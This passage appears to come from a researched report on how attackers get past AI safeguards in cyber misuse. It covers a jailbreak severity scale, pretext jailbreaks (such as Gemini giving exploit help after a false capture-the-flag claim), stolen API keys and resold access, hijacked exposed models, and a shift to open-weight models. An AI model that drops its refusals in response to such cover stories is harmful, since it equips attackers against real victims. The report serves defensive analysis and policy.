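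Two months later Anthropic reversed much of the restriction. Every Fable 5.1 user can now search source code for flaws, which covers most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain. Customers had pressed for fewer interruptions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

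### A public claim in the same week

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator made the public jailbreak claim that Anthropic rejected soon after the launch. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic dismissed Pliny's examples and told SecurityWeek that he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). It said that nearly all language models have this weakness and that its separate classifiers still worked. It also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain truly dangerous material. That search is useful evidence, but a company checking its own records may miss whatever its detectors missed the first time.

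Persuading a model to abandon a refusal is still a jailbreak in the usual sense. Pliny and Amazon had each found something, but there was no agreed way to measure how much either finding mattered.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a method, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

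| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same | It matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | One flaw only | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
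| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A technique may be very hard to reproduce and still yield an exploit that would impress a specialist.

The assessor combines the scores as follows:

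1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four. The total gives a provisional level.
3. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. The assessor may never lower it.

Reasons for raising the level include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

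Without the stopping rule, trivial findings could get alarming scores. A widely known prompt that makes a model repeat a textbook lesson on the first try would score highly for ease and discoverability, although a reader could get the same lesson from the textbook. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes such an example from Anthropic. It involves SQL injection, an old method of attacking website databases, and rates CJS-0 because it uses material from common tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

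### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with a hypothetical case in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and allowed attackers to run their own code on vulnerable servers.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021. The capability gain is therefore large, and the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique works only for this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. The assessor could then raise the final level, because a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

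Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0 even if it is public and works every time. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because the attacker's alternatives have changed.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CJS as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating software flaws. But a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, while CJS measures only what the jailbreak adds. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10, because anyone running an unpatched server needs to know that it remains dangerous.

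### Who sets the baseline

Since a zero on the first axis ends the assessment, the choice of comparison tools can decide the result. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models would make Amazon's finding CJS-0. An assessor who believed that the same bypass could reveal flaws only Mythos can find would score the gain above zero. The finding might then rate quite high, because the method was simple and the press had described it within days. With the scale, the two sides in June could have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a harder test to settle the disagreement.

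Counting rival hosted models in the baseline also creates a problem when two developers' models have the same weakness. Each company can point to the other's model, score its own jailbreak at zero and leave it unfixed, even though the attacker would lose the capability if both fixed it. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, because nobody can withdraw the copies already in circulation. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi therefore supports a zero score better than its comparison with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could restrict.

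The baseline also rises with every release. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a run of low scores would not mean that attackers had become less capable, since they might have better tools everywhere.

### Who should do the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a motive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but contest the severity and set their own deadlines for repairs. FAR.AI has its own interest in outside testing, but the conflict of interest he describes is still real.

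The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but it doesn't stop a developer from scoring the capability gain too low at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, and they want statistics published on how often a company overrules those experts. In the longer term, they want an outside body to grade reports, alert every affected company and set a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of software flaws in much this way since 1988.

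They support the CJS scale. In August, when it was still a draft by Anthropic and its partners, they asked other developers to join the work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have helped to write the scale, but that does not mean they grade their own models by it. Anthropic has begun using the scale's terms. In September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below.

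OpenAI has put more emphasis on responding quickly than on a public rating. For GPT-5.6, it promised to reproduce each reported jailbreak, counter it and test again, and to keep running automated attacks after release. Anthropic similarly promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to take immediate temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates the danger of a model, not of a particular jailbreak. OpenAI's CyberGym tests come closer to rating a jailbreak, because they measure how many hacking tasks a jailbroken model can complete. However, they do not show how many of those tasks an attacker could have completed with another tool.

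### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive security reports. The programme has unusually open terms but does not pay for reports.

| Programme | Who can report | Secrecy |
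|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No confidentiality agreement; finders can publish after agreeing the timing and can tell other affected companies |
| Anthropic, paid bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, paid bounty for the same risks | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |

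Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants in both paid bounties also submit to graders whose criteria they cannot see. They suspect that Anthropic treats hacking reports so much more openly than biological ones because of pressure from the June suspension. They also complain that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak, although Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal ones.

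Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no field for explaining a technique. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

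## False pretexts, stolen keys and resold access

Most public knowledge of how criminals get past safeguards comes from Google, Anthropic and other companies that caught people misusing their services. These companies can describe only the misuse they noticed. In many published cases, attackers kept using a restricted hosted model by lying about their purpose, using someone else's access, or both.

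### Students, competitors and auditors

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find flaws in a system they had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag hacking competition, and Gemini gave them information they could use on the real system. They used the same story in later requests, including some about phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware).

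An Iranian state-backed group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros also met refusals while researching custom malware. Its members posed as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper on security. They then exposed the address of their control server and an encryption key by asking for help with a script that contained both, which helped Google disrupt their wider campaign. The developer can still read whatever a user pastes in, even though a false story may deceive the model.

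Other attackers have claimed to be professionals. Anthropic reported in the same month that a state-backed espionage group had told Claude it was doing authorised security testing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers and similar devices. Google does not say how much useful help the group received.

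Google acknowledges that the questions in the 2025 competition case would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them. A model cannot confirm from the conversation alone that a user is a contestant or that a tester has a contract, and even a genuine contract might cover a different system. A model working as an agent has somewhat more evidence because it can inspect the machine's files, and a practice machine should not contain a real company's payroll. The model lacks that evidence when the attacker runs the commands and asks it only for advice.

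Even a real record as a tester proves little about what someone is doing now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers eight months of investigations, describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. The payments supposedly came from two companies this person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have shown a vetting team proof of honest work.

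Google responded to the 2025 cases by disabling the attackers' accounts and using what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. It says the model can now refuse to help with attacks of this kind, but it has not published refusal rates from before and after the change. Training against one cover story may also fail to stop a slightly different one, and a model that treated every student as a possible attacker would be less useful for teaching. Fable's blanket block on exploit development makes lying less useful to attackers, but it also hinders honest testers.

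### Replacing a banned account

Some attackers replace banned accounts in bulk. Google's May report describes software that registers accounts automatically, exploits free trials and pools accounts from several AI companies behind a single access point. Google linked such tools to two groups with ties to China. Pooling makes bans less effective because each closed account is only a small part of the supply and no single account contains the whole pattern of requests.

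The clearest published example of replacing banned accounts comes from outside hacking. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Few criminal groups have Alibaba's resources, but they may not need them, because the same suppliers seem to serve many customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies.

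Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and close all of that organisation's accounts together. If it sees signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it. This makes accounts harder to replace, because each new one needs a believable person behind it.

Criminals also trade in convincing identities. One group that Anthropic investigated had automated the creation of verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over the sessions they had just verified. Anthropic does not report that the group got past Anthropic's own checks this way, but an AI company that relies on similar checks should expect the same attacks. An attacker can also avoid the check by using the account of a customer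 who has already passed it.

### What a stolen key is worth

An API key is a secret code that lets software use a hosted model and identifies the account to charge. When a person logs in, the service usually issues a session token, a temporary code showing that they have logged in. Anyone who copies either one can use the model as if they were the customer. Thieves get some keys and tokens through phishing and malware, but customers also accidentally leave many keys in published code, apps and websites.

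Security companies call this theft LLMjacking, after "large language model". In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that thieves were already selling access to people banned by AI companies and to buyers in sanctioned countries. The restrictions had therefore helped create the demand. By February 2026, Morin's *LLMjacking*, also written for Sysdig, was describing an industrialised criminal marketplace.

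Anthropic lists three things that a thief gains from a key:

- **Resale value.** Established markets exist for stolen keys and accounts.
- **Free computing.** The owner pays for the thief's work, which is a considerable saving when an agent runs for hours.
- **Cover.** The developer's records attribute the activity to the owner.

Stolen keys do the most to weaken safeguards that rely on an account's history, because a thief inherits the owner's record and can spread a project over several keys. If the developer notices and closes the account, the victim loses access too. But a key stolen from an ordinary customer has the usual restrictions, so the thief still has to get each request past the model's refusals and classifiers.

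Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports on thefts of LLM access that Google's security firm Mandiant dealt with during the year. In some cases charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Google also found that the trade had begun to specialise, with some groups breaking in and collecting credentials while others run what Google calls "LLM mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it.

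*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of Google's findings, describes a reseller called Jet Night that offers "unlimited" use of what it claims are the leading models for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker supplying the service made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. A criminal who loses an account can replace it at that price, which is less than many legitimate subscriptions cost.

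Some sellers conceal where their product comes from. Google found in early 2026 that Xanthorox, which its makers advertised to criminals as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial services. The security company Bitsight found that stolen AI API keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Legitimate companies could cut off the access both products depend on, at least until the sellers find more.

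### A month on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-50029, where GTG (Generative Threat Group) is its label for a person or group it has observed misusing AI. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The attacker had built a tool to collect exposed keys and switch between them, so the malicious requests were mixed with the key owners' own.

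Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained access to at least 14 of them. The attacker took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from one campaign-management service. They then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows of other data, much of it from older breaches, and published search services on the dark web that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted movement by name.

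Stolen access does not explain all of this, because Claude also helped the attacker develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. A stricter classifier should block such work no matter who owns the key, but Anthropic did not release Fable, which has a wider safety margin, until June.

Anthropic does not say how it eventually detected the attacker or how many keys they used. It could read their exchanges with Claude, but it presumably knew much less about what they did elsewhere, including with the other AI models they used to check findings. Still, the attacker was active against dozens of organisations for a month, which suggests that the keys hid them rather well. In a separate case, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

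### The reseller that robbed its customers

People who buy stolen access cannot easily complain if they receive something else. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Some of those customers were probably looking only for a discount, and they became the supply for the next reseller. The case shows that a ban still hurts a criminal even when replacement access is cheap, because the buyer may get a weaker model than advertised and a thief may be reading their files.

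Anthropic describes another fake service whose malware stayed on the victim's computer. When the victim or the AI company reset a stolen login, the malware collected the new one and sent it to the thief. Changing a key therefore doesn't keep the thief out if the computer that uses it is still infected.

### GTG-50020 and the model it could not reach

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. The group then targeted the AI industry and tricked one vendor's automated testing system into handing over the credentials stored there, including the vendor's keys for models from several providers.

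The group switched its own work to those keys and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the vendor's expense. In a follow-on campaign, it used similar methods against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

This is fairly good evidence that a restriction held. The attackers kept trying to reach the model, and they already had working keys to other models. Anthropic is the only source and benefits from the story, but it is well placed to know, because anyone who reached the model would have left requests in the company's records. A thief using an approved tester's access might have been harder to spot.

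The limit on who could use the model stopped GTG-50020 before it could test the model's refusals or classifiers. A model with very few authorised users has few keys worth stealing, but a company can't protect a product for millions of customers this way. The vetted programmes fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic reports that several groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access.

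Such a group might choose an organisation like METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026 thieves stole one of METR's keys and used about $600,000 of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). The key worked only for public models. A later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*). There is no public evidence that GTG-50020 was responsible for either incident.

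### Finding and cancelling stolen access

Revoking a stolen key stops its use at once, but it is harder to say whether this hurts resellers, because they can switch to another key. Jet Night's outages, which it has admitted to on its public channel, are the best sign that it does. Heaton reports that Google thinks these outages happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys. Google's explanation is an inference about a single service, which was still selling subscriptions, but frequent outages would make "unlimited" access less attractive.

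No one can revoke a stolen key until someone notices the theft. A reseller that runs up $100,000 in a day is likely to attract attention, at least from a customer who pays the bill. METR was not paying for its credits, which may help explain the delay. A spending limit would contain the largest losses, but smaller thefts might not trigger it and so may go unnoticed the longest. If a company normally spends $2,000 a day on a model and sets a limit of $5,000, a thief who used $500 a day would stay under the limit and get $15,000 worth of computing in 30 days.

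Stronger logins help against stolen passwords but not necessarily against stolen sessions. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that used a fake sign-up page to persuade people to hand over their active sessions, which let the group in without a password or a second login check. Customers can reduce the damage by keeping keys out of published code, giving each key as few rights as possible and replacing keys regularly. Many companies seem not to have applied these ordinary precautions to their AI keys.

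Developers can look for the resellers as well as the stolen accounts. Google recommends analysing network data associated with services that pool access, since requests from many supposedly unrelated accounts may arrive through the same machines. This method is promising because it doesn't require recognising harmful requests. But honest businesses also combine many users' traffic, and neither Google nor Anthropic has published figures on how many resellers such methods catch or how many honest customers they affect. Figures on how long stolen keys keep working would be even more useful, because they would show whether any of these measures had shortened attackers' access.

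### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it sued ten people that December, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft alleged that the keys had come from public websites. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members of the network responsible, which it calls Storm-2139, altered the AI services they had broken into, then resold access with detailed instructions for producing harmful material.

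The material was mainly sexual images, including fake intimate images of celebrities, so the case is evidence about resale rather than hacking. The business would work much the same way if the customers wanted malware. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, places the alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

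A lawsuit can still penalize people who evade a ban by opening a new account, because their legal name stays the same. But lawsuits are slow. Microsoft took about five months from discovery to filing, longer than the hacktivist's entire campaign. An American court is also far more likely to reach a defendant in Britain than one in Iran.

### Hijacked models

Some attackers don't need a key because the owner has left a model open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions. They wanted the model to find targets, break in, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking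 a person for approval.

The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed settings. It had no working model behind it, so the finding shows what the operators intended but not whether the tool would have succeeded.

Other decoys have attracted similar visitors. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* reports that three operators tried to run hacking tools or agents on the company's decoys between March and May 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security recorded the previous winter. Pillar's decoys logged 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, from an operation that found exposed services, checked that they worked and sold access to them. These records show that many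 people are looking for open models, but decoys can't show how many real ones they find.

A developer's options depend on the kind of system the attacker has hijacked. Some exposed systems are gateways to a company's paid account with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the developer still filters and monitors requests sent through them. Others run an open-weight model on the victim's computers, where only the victim can detect the attacker and shut them out.

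In September 2026, Google reported that suspected Chinese spies were running AI models inside cloud systems they had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this let them use the victims' computing power and made outsiders less likely to see what the spies were doing.

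## Switching to less guarded and open-weight models

An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. This is a form of what criminologists call displacement, as when burglars move to the next street after one street gets better locks. If switching is easy, a refusal does little more than change which tool the attacker uses. Hosted models differ enough to make switching worth trying. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold between providers, and they warn that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, which comes with no filter and requires no account.

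### A refusal that cost two weeks at most

The best-documented example is an influence operation rather than a hacking campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and the report broadly followed the earlier plan. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, apparently made without its models.

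The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, running on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI concludes that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation. OpenAI could not see what happened between the refusal and the status report. Another model may have finished the plan, or some of the operation's staff, who numbered at least in the hundreds, may have written it. The campaign achieved very little, but the refusal doesn't seem to be the reason. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

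OpenAI only found out that the operation had gone ahead because the user came back. If an attacker switches to another model and doesn't return, the developer's records end with a refused request, and the safeguard appears to have worked.

### Open-weight models in real attacks

In the summer of 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that same summer that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to handle mundane tasks and develop advanced malware.

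These cases are good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but weaker evidence that safeguards caused them to switch. A Chinese group may have preferred a Chinese model from the start, without Claude or ChatGPT having refused its requests. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so an attacker who uses its models isn't necessarily running a private copy. And the groups may have increased their attacks for other reasons when they adopted AI.

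Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, collects warnings of much worse harm, made in April when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for example, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In the autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached Mythos's level of ability, and that little had changed in the month or more since its release. He thought an open-weight Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

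"Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed soon afterwards. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was right to be cautious, since victims may not discover an intrusion for months. But more disclosed flaws do not necessarily mean more damage, because defenders also use these models to find and fix flaws.

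### Why a ban cannot reach a downloaded copy

Developers cannot ban someone from using a downloaded model, because there is no account to close, and they cannot recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, notes that this loss of control is permanent and that anyone with a copy can often easily reverse the model's trained refusals.

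Some open-weight models have hardly any safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluated GLM-5.2 and found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits as an agent.

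A developer has more control before releasing a model's weights than after. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. After release, some control passes to the companies that rent out open-weight models on their own servers, which could choose to monitor and ban customers much as OpenAI does. An attacker can avoid these companies by running the model on private hardware or a victim's computer.

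### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's skill, but it does not acquire the classifiers or account checks, which are separate systems. It learns the refusals only if its developer includes them in the training data. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use that skill without the original safeguards.

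The collection of Claude's answers, of which Anthropic accuses Alibaba, has been observed. It is harder to establish whether distillation passes on dangerous hacking skill, as people fear. A company that distils another's model also trains its own in many other ways, so outsiders cannot easily tell where a particular ability came from. Claude's classifiers should also block many of the answers that would teach the most about exploits. But ordinary programming answers get through, and a model that becomes better at programming is likely to become better at hacking.

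### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

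A lag measured this way grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also points out that the comparison leaves out companies' private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading models in October scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

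The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can be close to the leaders in general ability but far behind in hacking. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

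Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot released the Kimi weights.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
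| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, new simulated networks (AISI) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of Kimi's weights |

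Open-weight models can be less far behind in hacking than they are overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from December 2025 overall but to one from February 2026 in hacking. The measured gap also depends on the type of test. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on a long simulated attack. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train models for tests they have seen, so the gap on private tests may be the better estimate for unfamiliar work.

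### The cheapest adequate route

A simple model helps to show when these alternatives defeat a safeguard. It is this reference's own, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an attacker needs one piece of work, such as an exploit, and can get it in four ways:

- Get past a hosted model's safeguards, using their own accounts.
- Do the same with stolen access.
- Use another model that does not refuse.
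- Pay a person.

Each route burdens the attacker with fees, time, failed attempts and the risk of getting caught. The attacker ignores any route that cannot do the job and takes the least burdensome of the rest. A safeguard therefore matters only if it makes that route more burdensome.

Suppose getting past the safeguards takes $1,500 of work. An attacker with their own accounts also loses $1,500 to bans, while one with stolen access pays $500 for a key. The developer then improves its classifier, which raises the cost of the work to $6,000. The table shows the effect on two tasks, one that an open-weight model can do and one that is too hard for it.

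| Route | Before the improvement | After, easier task | After, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own accounts | $3,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Stolen access | $2,000 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Open-weight model | $2,500 (easier task only) | $2,500 | Cannot do it |
| Paid specialist | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| **Cheapest adequate route** | **$2,000** | **$2,500** | **$6,500** |

The better classifier adds $4,500 to the cost of using the hosted model for either task. On the easier task, the attacker switches to the open-weight model and pays only $500 more, but on the harder task they pay the full $4,500 increase. If the exploit is worth $5,000 to them, the classifier prevents the harder attack and leaves the easier one profitable.

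Further improvements to the safeguards soon stop raising the attacker's costs. Even if the developer made its safeguards impossible to beat, the cost of the harder task would rise only to $8,000, because the attacker would hire the specialist. The cost of the easier task would stay at $2,500. A rival's hosted model with weaker safeguards would limit the attacker's costs in the same way.

Attackers don't know in advance everything each route will require, and some will give up or stick with a familiar tool. They can also choose a different route for each stage of an operation. A group might sort stolen files with a free model and save its stolen keys to a stronger model for the exploit the free model cannot write. Safeguards are then most useful on the few steps that only the best models can do.

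### What defenders can do with the time

Restricting a model delays attackers at most until an adequate alternative appears. The delay may be shorter if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals access first. For some tasks there is no delay, because an alternative already exists. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's demonstration.

For harder tasks, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a more difficult version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi refused no requests, and each of its successful runs cost about $42. As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders. Still, as a rough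 estimate for attacks of this kind, limiting access to Mythos 5 gained defenders no more than about five months.

In December, the restriction was still delaying attacks that need a stronger model. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

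AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the strongest closed systems. That time helps only if software makers fix flaws and people install the fixes before the gap closes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders use a restricted model to find 100 serious flaws, each on the same number of machines. After six months, an open-weight model can find them too. By then the software makers have fixed 80 of the flaws, and 70% of machines have those fixes. This has removed 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the exposure, and attackers with the new model can look for the remaining 44%.

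A published fix can help attackers for a while because it may reveal the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and produced working exploits for six versions, at about $1,000 each. Lambert notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack and that the attacker would still have to get someone to visit a malicious website. Still, if defenders publish a fix in month two and deliver it in month four, they may lose two of the months that the restriction gained.

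*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already settled the question of whether to restrict Mythos. The claim was premature. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released that month, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 until November. Uren was right that the restriction could not last, but defenders can fix many flaws in five months if the fixes are installed on the vulnerable machines.

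### Why some attackers still want hosted models

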